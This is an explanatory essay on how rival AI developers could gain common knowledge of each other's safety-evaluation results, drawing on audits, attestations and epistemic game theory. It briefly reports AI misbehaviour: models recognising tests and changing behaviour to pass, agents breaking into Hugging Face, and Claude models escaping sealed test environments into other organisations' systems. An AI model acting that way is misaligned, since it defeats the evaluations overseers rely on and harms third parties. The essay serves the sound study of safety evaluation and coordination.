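# Common knowledge and credible certification of AI safety evaluations shared between developers

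## What developers would need to know about each other's safety tests

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before deciding what to train or release next. Each company learns about its rivals' tests mainly from what those rivals choose to publish. The study of common knowledge and credible certification of safety evaluations concerns what these companies would have to know about one another's tests before they could act cautiously together, and what evidence could give them that knowledge. It draws on logic and game theory from the late 1960s onwards, and on the much newer practice of auditing AI companies.

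Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to start a large training run. Staff at both companies consider the run risky because the resulting model might be able to do much of the work of building its own successor, and might be hard to control while doing it. Either company could postpone its run, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. If A waits and B trains, the risk from B's model remains and A falls behind.

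Both companies also take seriously an evaluation that checks whether the best model a company already has, released or not, poses the danger in question. If B's model fails, the danger already exists in B's data centres, and A will achieve little by waiting. So A would hold back if it were sure that B had passed and would hold back too, and B would hold back on the same terms. A promise of this form, to take a safety measure provided that rivals do the same, is a conditional pledge. Suppose both companies pass. They would both rather wait together than race, but they may still race because neither is sure enough that the other has passed and will hold back.

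Developers sometimes hold back a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued. It added that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. Competitors had little evidence for any of this beyond OpenAI's word.

### Safety evaluations and what it means to pass one

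A safety evaluation is a test or investigation of whether an AI system, or the company running it, poses a specified danger. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the common form, in which researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test for ability in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for, or examine the company's safety procedures. Developer A has reason to care about developer B's procedures as well as its model, because a model that is harmless under close monitoring may be more dangerous when the monitoring has gaps.

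The developer normally runs its own evaluations and publishes the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, though NPR notes that the card can give little detail about how the developer reached them. Non-profits also run evaluations, among them METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is prominent in the field, and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. So do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit these bodies' pre-release tests with finding safety issues that developers then addressed. A rival could also run the evaluation, but B would then have to give A access to its most valuable model. More generally, Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer has the access a good evaluation requires but also a conflict of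 interest, while outsiders may lack both.

A model passes a safety test if its result falls on the safe side of a threshold that the parties fixed before the evaluation. A company that has already seen its score could choose a threshold that the score passes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none of them reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The models therefore passed on self-improvement but not on the other two risks, and OpenAI released them with safeguards designed for those two.

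The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage procedure. The developer first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If developer B tells developer A that its model passed, this can mean either that the model is too weak to be dangerous or that it is strong and B's safeguards held up in testing. A would want to know which, since B could loosen a safeguard later without training anything new.

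People can also disagree about whether a result crosses a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and much other internal data, so a lack of evidence does not explain the disagreement. A and B would have to agree beforehand on whose interpretation to use.

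They would also have to settle what counts as the same evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The closest thing to a shared test so far is probably the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed the risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, working against the companies using them.

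### Five claims in "B passed"

When B announces that it has passed, the announcement is only as good a reason for A to wait as the following five claims, taken together:

1. Someone ran the evaluation, and ran all of it.
2. The model in the evaluation is the model that matters.
3. The result is the one B states.
4. The evaluation measures the danger.
5. A and B each know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

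Evaluations differ greatly in size, so a developer would need to know more than whether a competitor's model was evaluated. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its model Astra before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its scope, ran the evaluation in the four days it eventually got, and disclosed the conditions. A competitor who heard only that an outside body had tested Astra, and assumed a 20-day evaluation, would have been wrong.

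The choice of model is a larger problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the company is about to release. Apollo, which itself evaluates AI systems, argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. This matters even more for A, whose decision about a training run depends on what B has in house. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that unreleased internal models were behind much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A rival would have learned very little about those models from a certificate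 for the one on public sale.

A developer could also swap one model for another. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API. An evaluator with this kind of access has to trust the company about which model is answering and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out, cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers later get. Even if the two match at first, Brundage and colleagues warn, developers change their systems so often that an accurate conclusion may mislead in some respects within days or weeks.

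B may report its result selectively. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Using an outside evaluator does not solve this problem if the company controls what the evaluator publishes. METR did its work on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had more freedom at Anthropic later that year. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. (Redaction is the removal of non-public information from an evaluator's report at the developer's demand.) Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate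 other AI developers". This is a reasonable aim, but A is one of those other developers, so B has the most reason to hide the evidence from the company that most needs it to check B's result.

The evaluation may also be honest and complete but fail to measure the danger it was meant to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test whose questions about pathogens might measure the ability to make a weapon or merely general knowledge of microbiology. Hacking exercises raise a similar doubt because they may reward skill at puzzles. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. In all these cases, B could pass in good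 faith and still have a dangerous model, and A could check every document without finding anything wrong.

### Audits, certificates and attestations

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it; an audit can include both. An auditor who can read B's logs and talk to B's staff is well placed to verify that B ran the evaluation and reported its result faithfully. A could verify this itself if B published everything, but developers refuse to do so, and not only for self-serving reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially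 sensitive. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions with the public.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access to some or all of what the developer's staff can see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around the developer's own claims, each of which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This suits A and B because B must spell out its claims before anyone vouches for them.

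A certificate is a statement by someone other than the developer that an evaluation took place and what it found, so a developer's own system card is not a certificate, however carefully it was written. A certificate can follow an audit or a much lighter check, and A cannot tell from the word "passed" how hard the certifier looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show this. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out deception on any substantive matter. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

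An attestation is a machine-checkable proof, by hardware or cryptography, that a stated computation ran on a stated model. It can help show which model the evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype in which the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The commitment is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. The proofs would let A rule out a swap of models during the test, but A would still need other means to find out whether B had a stronger model elsewhere. They also can't show whether the test questions were good. Judging that takes people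 who understand the danger and can criticise the design of the test.

### A letter to each, or an announcement to both

The tools so far concern what is true of B, not what A and B know about each other's knowledge. For example, a host might move a dinner to a new restaurant and write privately to each of two guests, Ruth and Tom, who care mostly about eating together. Both now know the new address, but Ruth does not know whether Tom received a letter. If he did not, he will be at the old restaurant, and she may go there to find him. Tom may reason the same way about her. The new address is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, though each may be unsure whether the others do.

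The host could add a line to Ruth's letter telling her that Tom has one too. She still couldn't tell whether Tom's letter has a matching line, and so whether he expects her at the new place. If the host instead announces the change with both guests in the room, each hears it, sees the other hear it, and sees that the other has noticed them hearing it. The address is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

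Suppose an auditor visits two developers, A and B, and tells each in confidence that the other has passed its safety tests. A now knows that B passed, but not whether B has received its own report. If B hasn't, B is still unsure about A and will probably train, in which case A had better train too. Even if A learns that B got its report, A still needs to know whether B knows that A got one. If B thinks A hasn't, B will expect A to train. Each answer raises another question of the same kind. Whether A and B need to answer all of them, or only need a high degree of confidence, depends on how much each stands to lose by waiting while the other trains.

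A joint meeting, or a certificate that each company can see the other reading, would end the series, but it would only make it common knowledge that the auditor has vouched for B. The companies would have common knowledge that B passed only if both trust the auditor and know that they both do. If A privately doubts the auditor, or merely suspects that B does, the announcement leaves A and B roughly where the letters did. Redactions also limit what can become common knowledge. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the public see a summary or a redacted version while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Under that arrangement, A and B would share the summary and little else.

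### Why the question became practical in 2026

This was mostly a question for theorists until 2026, when the laboratories' own agents began to cause trouble elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) recounts OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) describes how Claude models got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters, and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who disagreed. At the White House on 29 September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary document that included a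 pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like" access in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed on 16 November, with four outside organisations taking part. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the terms far narrower than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

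## Private, mutual and common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis named and explicitly defined "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969). The host creates it by telling Ruth and Tom the new address together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Friedell with the first mathematical analysis, in a 1967 technical report. Economists usually work with a model from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Computer scientists use much the same model to study networks in which each machine has only the information it started with and what it has received since. With this model, one can work out exactly what two developers know about each other after any exchange of messages.

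### States, cells and operators

The model begins with a set of possible states of the world. Each state describes everything relevant, including which messages have arrived, and exactly one state is the true one. Developer A usually cannot tell which one it is. Two states are in the same cell for A if A has the same information in both. Every state is in exactly one of A's cells, so the cells form a partition. Developer B has its own partition.

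An event is a set of states. Let P be the event that B passed its evaluation. A knows P if B passed in every state of A's current cell. If B failed in any of those states, A cannot rule out a failure. Write K_A P for the set of states in which A knows P. This set is itself an event, which B may or may not know, so K_B K_A P is the set of states in which B knows that A knows that B passed.

If only A knows P, the knowledge is private. If both know it, P is mutual knowledge, and E P ("everyone knows P") is the set of states in which this is so. Applying E a second time gives E²P, the states in which everyone knows that everyone knows P. P is common knowledge, written C P, in the states that belong to every event in the resulting series:

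C P = E P ∩ E²P ∩ E³P ∩ …

Two other definitions pick out the same states without requiring anyone to check an infinite series one item at a time. One defines common knowledge, C P, as a fixed point, the largest event X for which X = E(P ∩ X). When X holds, everyone knows both that B passed and that X holds. (X has to be the largest such event because the empty event also satisfies the equation.) Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, think this is closer to how common knowledge arises. People who hear an announcement together enter a situation that they all recognise, rather than learning infinitely many facts separately.

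Aumann's own definition uses the partitions. The states that can be reached from the true state by moving within A's cell, then within B's cells, then A's again, for any number of steps, form one cell of the "meet", which is the finest partition whose cells are each a union of A's cells and also of B's. P is common knowledge exactly when B passed in every state of the meet cell that contains the true state. This matches the infinite series because each step adds a level. The first step, through A's cell, covers what A knows, the next step, through B's cells, covers what A knows about B's knowledge, and so on.

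Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, state a theorem, which they credit to Aumann, that gives a shortcut for establishing common knowledge. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it happens. P is common knowledge if some self-evident event contains the true state and lies inside P.

### A report and an acknowledgment

Suppose B sends A a report if it passes its evaluation, and sends nothing if it fails. A acknowledges any report that it receives. Either message may go astray, but for the moment assume that a report is never false. There are four states:

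- w0: B failed.
- w1: B passed, but its report never reached A.
- w2: The report reached A, but A's acknowledgment never reached B.
- w3: Both messages arrived.

A has received nothing in w0 and w1 and has the report in w2 and w3, so its cells are {w0, w1} and {w2, w3}. B knows its own result, but when no acknowledgment arrives it cannot tell whether the report or the acknowledgment was lost, so its cells are {w0}, {w1, w2} and {w3}.

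| Statement | States in which it is true |
|---|---|
| B passed | w1, w2, w3 |
| A knows that B passed | w2, w3 |
| B knows that A knows that B passed | w3 |
| A knows that B knows that A knows that B passed | none |

The last statement fails even if the true state is w3, where everything has gone well. A has sent its acknowledgment but can't tell whether B has received it, so A's cell at w3 also contains w2, where B is still waiting for the acknowledgment and thinks that A may never have received the report.

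The meet has one cell, which contains all four states. From w3, A's cell leads to w2, B's cell leads from there to w1, and A's cell leads from there to w0, where B failed. So B's pass is not common knowledge in any state. This is true even at w3, where A and B have both ruled out w0, because A thinks it possible that B thinks it possible that A thinks it possible that B failed.

B could acknowledge the acknowledgment. That would split w3 into two states, one in which this third message arrives and one in which it doesn't. If it arrives, the last statement in the table becomes true. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, so there is still a path back to w0, now one step longer.

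### What a public announcement changes

Suppose that an auditor whom both companies trust completely announces in front of them that B passed. *Logics of public communications* (Plaza, 1989) treats an announcement as an operation on the model that removes every state in which the announced statement is false. Here it removes w0, so A's cells become {w1} and {w2, w3}, and B's become {w1, w2} and {w3}. These cells still link w3 to w2 and w2 to w1, but B passed in all three states. P therefore immediately becomes common knowledge in every remaining state, including w1, where A never received B's report. The companies may still be unsure which of their own messages arrived.

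In w3 the auditor has told A and B something both already knew. Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to explain why this can matter. Some children have been playing in the mud, and each can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that its own forehead is muddy. Suppose exactly two, Alice and Bob, are muddy. Both can see mud, so both already know what the father has told them. But Alice sees mud only on Bob. As far as she knows, her own forehead could be clean, and then Bob would see no mud. So before the father speaks, she does not know that Bob knows there is any mud.

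After the announcement, Alice can reason that if she were clean, Bob would have worked out at the first question that he was muddy. Bob answers no, so she knows that she is muddy and answers yes to the second question, as does Bob. Without the announcement, both would keep answering no however often their father asked. With k muddy children, the fact that there is some mud is known only up to level k − 1 of the series before the announcement, and the children need level k. Halpern and Moses note that it would not have helped if the father had told each child privately.

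Plaza's paper started public announcement logic, which can express what would be true after an announcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, anything this logic expresses about individual parties' knowledge can also be expressed without mentioning announcements. For example, "A would know Q after hearing P" is equivalent to "if P is true, then A already knows that Q would hold once someone had announced P". So one can in principle calculate an announcement's effect from what the parties know before it.

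An announcement does not always make the announced statement common knowledge, because some statements become false when announced. Suppose the auditor announces "B passed and A does not know it" in w1, where this is true. The announcement rules out every world except w1, so A now knows that B passed, and the statement is no longer true. This problem can arise with statements about what someone does not know, but not with test results, since announcing a result does not change it.

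### Why more messages do not help

In the example, each extra acknowledgment left a path back to w0. Halpern and Moses prove that this is true in general, using a problem posed by the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, but if one attacks alone he loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. The problem is to find how many messages they need, supposing that every message they send that night gets through.

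No number of messages is enough. The first of the proof's two parts shows that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Suppose the generals have a plan under which neither ever attacks alone. A general who attacks would also attack in every other state he can't tell apart from the true one, because he has the same information there. By assumption, the other general attacks in those states too. So whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking, which makes the joint attack a self-evident event and therefore common knowledge.

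Second, unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Suppose a fact is common knowledge after an exchange of messages, and the last message to arrive went to the second general. The first general cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would have the same information if it had been lost. When a fact is common knowledge, each party knows that it is, so the first general would also know this if the message had been lost. The fact would therefore still be common knowledge with one fewer message delivered. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, so the fact would have been common knowledge even if no message had arrived. Since the generals do not attack without hearing from each other, they never attack.

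Even a large number of acknowledgments can't always replace common knowledge. Although a finite level of mutual knowledge is enough for the muddy children, the generals need more. They can reach any finite level if enough messages get through, but none is enough to guarantee an attack.

If two developers could communicate only through unreliable messages, and each would pause only with a guarantee that neither would ever pause alone, they would never pause. Requiring such a guarantee is very demanding. Halpern and Moses point out that the generals can easily find a plan under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too.

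### Delays, clocks and weaker kinds of common knowledge

A channel that never loses a message is not enough for common knowledge either, if nobody can be sure when the message arrives. Suppose that a message from B to A arrives either immediately or after exactly one minute, and that both know this. B sends its report at noon without writing the time on it. B can't be sure that A has it until 12:01. A may have received the report the instant B sent it, so A has to wait a minute after receipt to be sure that B knows A has it. Since A may have received it as late as 12:01, B can't be sure that A knows this until 12:02. Every further round of "B knows that A knows" takes another minute, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so A and B never reach it.

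The difficulty disappears if the delay is always exactly one minute, or if both companies have the same accurate clock and B writes the time on the report. The report is then common knowledge at 12:01. But real clocks differ slightly, and people do not take in a sentence at the same instant. Halpern and Moses prove that under any such uncertainty nothing new ever becomes common knowledge. Strictly speaking, this also applies to the father's announcement to his children and the auditor's announcement to A and B.

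People nevertheless make agreements and keep them. Part of the explanation is that they rarely need to act at exactly the same moment, and Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge for looser kinds of coordination. They keep the fixed-point definition and change what "everyone knows" means in it:

- In ε-common knowledge, everyone comes to know the fact within some interval of length ε. This supports actions that are sure to happen within ε of each other. If A and B are both certain to read a published certificate within the same day, they can guarantee to stop their training runs within a day of each other.
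- In eventual common knowledge, everyone comes to know the fact at some time, with no limit on how long it takes. It supports a guarantee that if one party acts, the other will do so sooner or later. A message that always arrives, but may take arbitrarily long, is enough to produce it.
- In timestamped common knowledge, everyone knows the fact at a given time on their own clock. A certificate that takes effect at noon on Friday would produce this if both companies were sure to have it by then.

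These variants do not solve the problem when messages can be lost. Even if the generals require only that the second eventually follow the first into battle, no plan can guarantee it. For a certifier, it is therefore more important that the certificate reaches everyone than that it reaches them simultaneously.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, go further and argue that the original definition was too strict in requiring all parties to have the knowledge at the same instant. Their definition concerns what each party knows when a particular event happens to it, and these events can be hours apart. When B sends the report, it knows that A, on receiving it, will know that B knew its contents when sending it, and so on without end. Their example is a carrier pigeon that always arrives but takes seven to eight hours. On their definition, the content of its note is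 common knowledge between the sender at dispatch and the recipient on arrival. Where nobody's knowledge changes over time, their definition agrees with the original one.

They also give an exact condition for messages whose content is true whenever someone sends them. The content is common knowledge in the new sense if and only if, in every possible history, the message is either both sent and received or neither. The four-state example fails this test because in w1, B sends a report that A never receives. If the channel never lost a report, w1 would not exist, and nothing would connect w2 and w3 to w0. The new definition therefore does not help in the original attack problem or in the e-mail game, a later version with payoffs.

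Their version of common knowledge is still useful. In one of their games, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but may take anywhere from one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, so a general who waited for it would miss the attack. But the first general can start preparing when he sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives, and neither has a reason to do otherwise. Similarly, two AI developers would each need to have the certificate before having to commit to their next training run.

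### Agreeing to disagree

A and B may also estimate the probability that B's model is dangerous. Aumann's paper is best known for a theorem about such estimates. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of the probability of some event are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal, even if each person has seen evidence that the other has not.

The proof starts with the cell of the meet that contains the true state. This cell is a union of A's cells. A's estimate is common knowledge, so it is the same number, *a*, in each of them. The probability of danger across the whole meet cell is a weighted average of those numbers, so it also equals *a*. The meet cell is also a union of B's cells, so by the same reasoning this probability equals B's estimate. The two estimates are therefore the same.

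Mutual knowledge of the estimates does not guarantee that they agree. In an example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely states, s1 to s4, and a model is dangerous only in s1 and s4. A can tell only whether the state is in {s1, s2} or {s3, s4}, and B only whether it is in {s1, s2, s3} or {s4}. The true state is s1, so A's estimate that the model is dangerous is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate. However, B thinks the state may be s3, where A could not tell whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. B therefore does not know that A knows B's estimate, so the estimates are not common knowledge.

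If A and B announce their estimates, the disagreement does not last. B announces 1/3, which rules out s4, where B's estimate would have been 1. A's estimate is still 1/2, and when A publicly repeats it, this rules out s3, where A would now have known that the model was safe. B is left with s1 and s2 and moves to 1/2. Aumann concludes that such exchanges continue until the estimates match. Aaronson adds in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the parties can reach approximate agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, using computations they can perform efficiently.

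The assumptions are strong. Both sides must start with the same prior and calculate correctly from it, and each must know how the other gets its information. Aumann argues that this last condition adds no further restriction, since the description of a state can include how each person learns things. Both sides must also trust each other's announcements. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this might count against the common prior, though not conclusively, because the disagreement could also arise from people suspecting each other of systematic mistakes.

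METR and Anthropic each knew the other's view when they disagreed over the early-warning threshold. If they had met all the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem, they would have agreed even if they had seen very different evidence. They may have had different priors about how AI research speeds up, or doubted each other's reasoning. They may also have interpreted the threshold differently, and the theorem does not apply to disputes about what a word means.

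A bare estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias. One announces a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, which could be based on one head in one toss or three heads in four. The listener needs several rounds of exchange, or the data itself, to know how much weight to give the estimate. Similarly, a developer who hears only that an evaluator thinks a rival's model is probably safe can't tell how much evidence supports that judgment.

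Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of the theorem for their own definition, but only for events whose truth does not change with time. If I write to you on Monday that it is raining today, and you read this on a sunny Tuesday, we can have common knowledge that we hold opposite opinions about whether it is raining "today". The claim "B's best model is safe" has the same problem, because B may have a better model by the time A reads the certificate. A certificate should therefore name the model and the date.

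### Common knowledge and common belief

In all of these models, whatever someone knows is true, because the true state always lies in their current cell of the partition. If A knows that B passed, then B passed in every state in A's cell, including the true one. Halpern and Moses treat this property as the main difference between knowledge and belief. The four-state example used this property in assuming that reports are never false, and Gonczarowski and Moses rely on it when they require every message to be true when it is sent.

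Real certifiers make mistakes. Suppose a certifier scores B's test and announces to both companies that B passed. In state g, B did pass and the score is right. In state b, B failed, but the certifier misread the results and B did not notice. Neither company can tell g from b, so both states remain possible after the announcement. The certifier's report is common knowledge, but neither A nor B knows that B passed, even in g, where it did.

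In practice, A and B may never think of b, or may dismiss it. We can describe this by replacing each company's cell with the set of states it takes seriously, which may not include the true state. If both companies take only g seriously, they have common belief that B passed, meaning that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* makes the same point about a version of the muddy-children puzzle in which a cook addresses some messy diners. His announcement creates common knowledge, rather than just common belief, only on the assumption that he is telling the truth.

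Common belief can coordinate two companies as well as common knowledge can, because each company acts on what it believes. In state b, A and B would both hold back from their next runs, each correctly confident that the other was doing the same. But B would keep using a dangerous model that both companies believed was safe. More careful companies would give b some small probability, so they would be less than certain of the result and of each other. Common p-belief adapts common knowledge to that case.

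## When coordination needs common knowledge and when near-certainty is enough

How sure A and B must be of each other depends on what each could gain or lose. Suppose both passed the evaluation. If both hold back from their next training runs, each gets a payoff of 2. A company that holds back while the other goes ahead gets −3, and one that goes ahead gets 0 whatever the other does.

| If both passed | B holds back | B goes ahead |
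|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 0 |
| A goes ahead | A gets 0, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If either company failed, waiting achieves little, so holding back pays −3 whatever the other does, and going ahead still pays 0.

Let q be A's probability that both companies passed and that B will hold back. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3, while going ahead gives it 0. So A should hold back only if q is at least 3/5. The same is true of B. Each would therefore accept up to a 40 per cent risk of waiting alone.

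When it is common knowledge that both passed, this game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither company would gain by changing its own plan alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both go ahead. Both companies prefer the first, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Going ahead together is always an equilibrium with these payoffs. The question is whether holding back together can also be one when the companies have less than common knowledge.

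### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a threshold of 3/5 may not be easy to reach even with reliable messages. In a version with companies A and B, an auditor tests both models and tells only A whether both passed. Before the tests, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one will fail. If both pass, A's computer automatically e-mails B's, B's confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each company then sees how many e-mails its computer has received and decides what to do.

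Suppose first that B has received nothing. Either someone failed, which had probability 0.1, or both passed and the first e-mail got lost, which had probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. B's probability that both passed is therefore 0.009/0.109, or about 0.08, and B goes ahead.

Suppose A knows both passed but has received no confirmation. Either its e-mail got lost (probability 0.01), or the e-mail arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that B has the e-mail is therefore 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.497. If B doesn't have it, B will go ahead. So even if B would hold back after receiving the e-mail, A's expected payoff from holding back is at most 5(0.497) − 3, or about −0.51, and A goes ahead.

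Next, suppose B received and confirmed the first e-mail but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, B gives a probability of 0.497 to A's having received the confirmation. As we have just seen, A will go ahead if it hasn't, so B goes ahead too. The same argument applies to each further e-mail. Even if twenty get through, so that A and B have many levels of mutual knowledge that both passed, neither holds back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* follows the same steps with payoffs of 2 and −4, which put the threshold at 2/3.

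A more reliable network would not help. Even if only one e-mail in a million got lost, a company that received no confirmation of its last e-mail would think it slightly less than 50% likely that the other company had received it. Either the e-mail or the confirmation must have been lost, and the e-mail is slightly more likely, because the confirmation would have been sent only if the e-mail had arrived.

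The generals in the coordinated attack problem failed because they insisted on a guarantee. A and B fail even without insisting on one, which Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, attribute to each side choosing in its own interest after seeing its messages. Suppose A and B could commit in advance to a plan in which A holds back whenever both passed and B holds back whenever it gets the first e-mail. If both passed, A's expected payoff would be 2(0.99) − 3(0.01) = 1.95. Without that commitment, A would prefer to go ahead when no confirmation came. Confirmation fails to arrive in only about 2 per cent of the cases in which both passed, but B has to allow for A going ahead, A has to allow for B's response, and the plan breaks down.

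The argument also depends on the threshold being above one half. Suppose a company that holds back loses only 1 in every case where it used to lose 3. The expected payoff is now 3q − 1, so the threshold is 1/3. B still goes ahead if it receives nothing. But the second step fails, because A's probability of 0.497 is now above the threshold. If B would hold back after receiving the first e-mail, A can expect about 0.49 from holding back without a confirmation. B then has reason to hold back when it gets that e-mail, since it knows that both passed and that A is holding back. In this equilibrium, when both passed, both hold back 99 per cent of the time.

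### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines the version of common knowledge needed for this kind of problem. A company p-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least p, given its information. An event is common p-belief if both companies p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

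Common p-belief can be checked with a shortcut like the one that uses self-evident events for common knowledge. An event F is p-evident if both companies p-believe F whenever it happens. An event E is common p-belief in a given state if and only if some p-evident event F contains that state, and both companies p-believe E whenever F happens. If p is 1 and every state has a positive probability, common p-belief is the same as common knowledge.

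With a threshold of 3/5, A and B can hold back together only if it is common 3/5-belief that both passed. Take any equilibrium in which they sometimes hold back together, and let F be the event that they do. Whenever F happens, each company knows that it is holding back and assigns probability at least 3/5 to both having passed and the other holding back. So F is 3/5-evident, and whenever it happens, both companies 3/5-believe that both passed. Common 3/5-belief is also sufficient in the e-mail game and in the other examples below where a company that has received a message is certain that both passed and doubts only what the other will do.

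In the e-mail game, both companies 3/5-believe that both passed once the first e-mail has arrived. For both to 3/5-believe that they both believe this, the confirmation must arrive too, because until then A gives only a 0.497 probability that B believes it. Each further level requires another e-mail, and the exchange always stops. So there was no chance that it would become common 3/5-belief that both had passed, even though the chance that both would pass was 90 per cent.

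Such a large gap is impossible when p is below one half. Morris and Shin give a result, which they credit to Kajii and Morris, for people who start with the same prior. If an event has probability 1 − δ, then the probability that it is common p-belief is at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

This holds however badly the people communicate. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a failure and the threshold is 1/3, then at least 80 per cent of the time it is common 1/3-belief that both passed.

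Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, warns against a similar-sounding condition, iterated p-belief. This requires that A p-believes that both passed, A p-believes that B p-believes it, A p-believes that B p-believes that A p-believes it, and so on, and likewise starting with B. Whether we take these statements separately or together matters for probabilities, though not for knowledge, because someone can be 95 per cent sure of each of two things but less than 95 per cent sure of both. For p as close to 1 as one likes, Morris constructs events that are almost always iterated p-belief but never common r-belief for any r above one half. An auditor could therefore ask A and B about every level in turn, hear "almost certainly" each time, and still have no assurance that A and B could hold back together.

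### A public report that either company might miss

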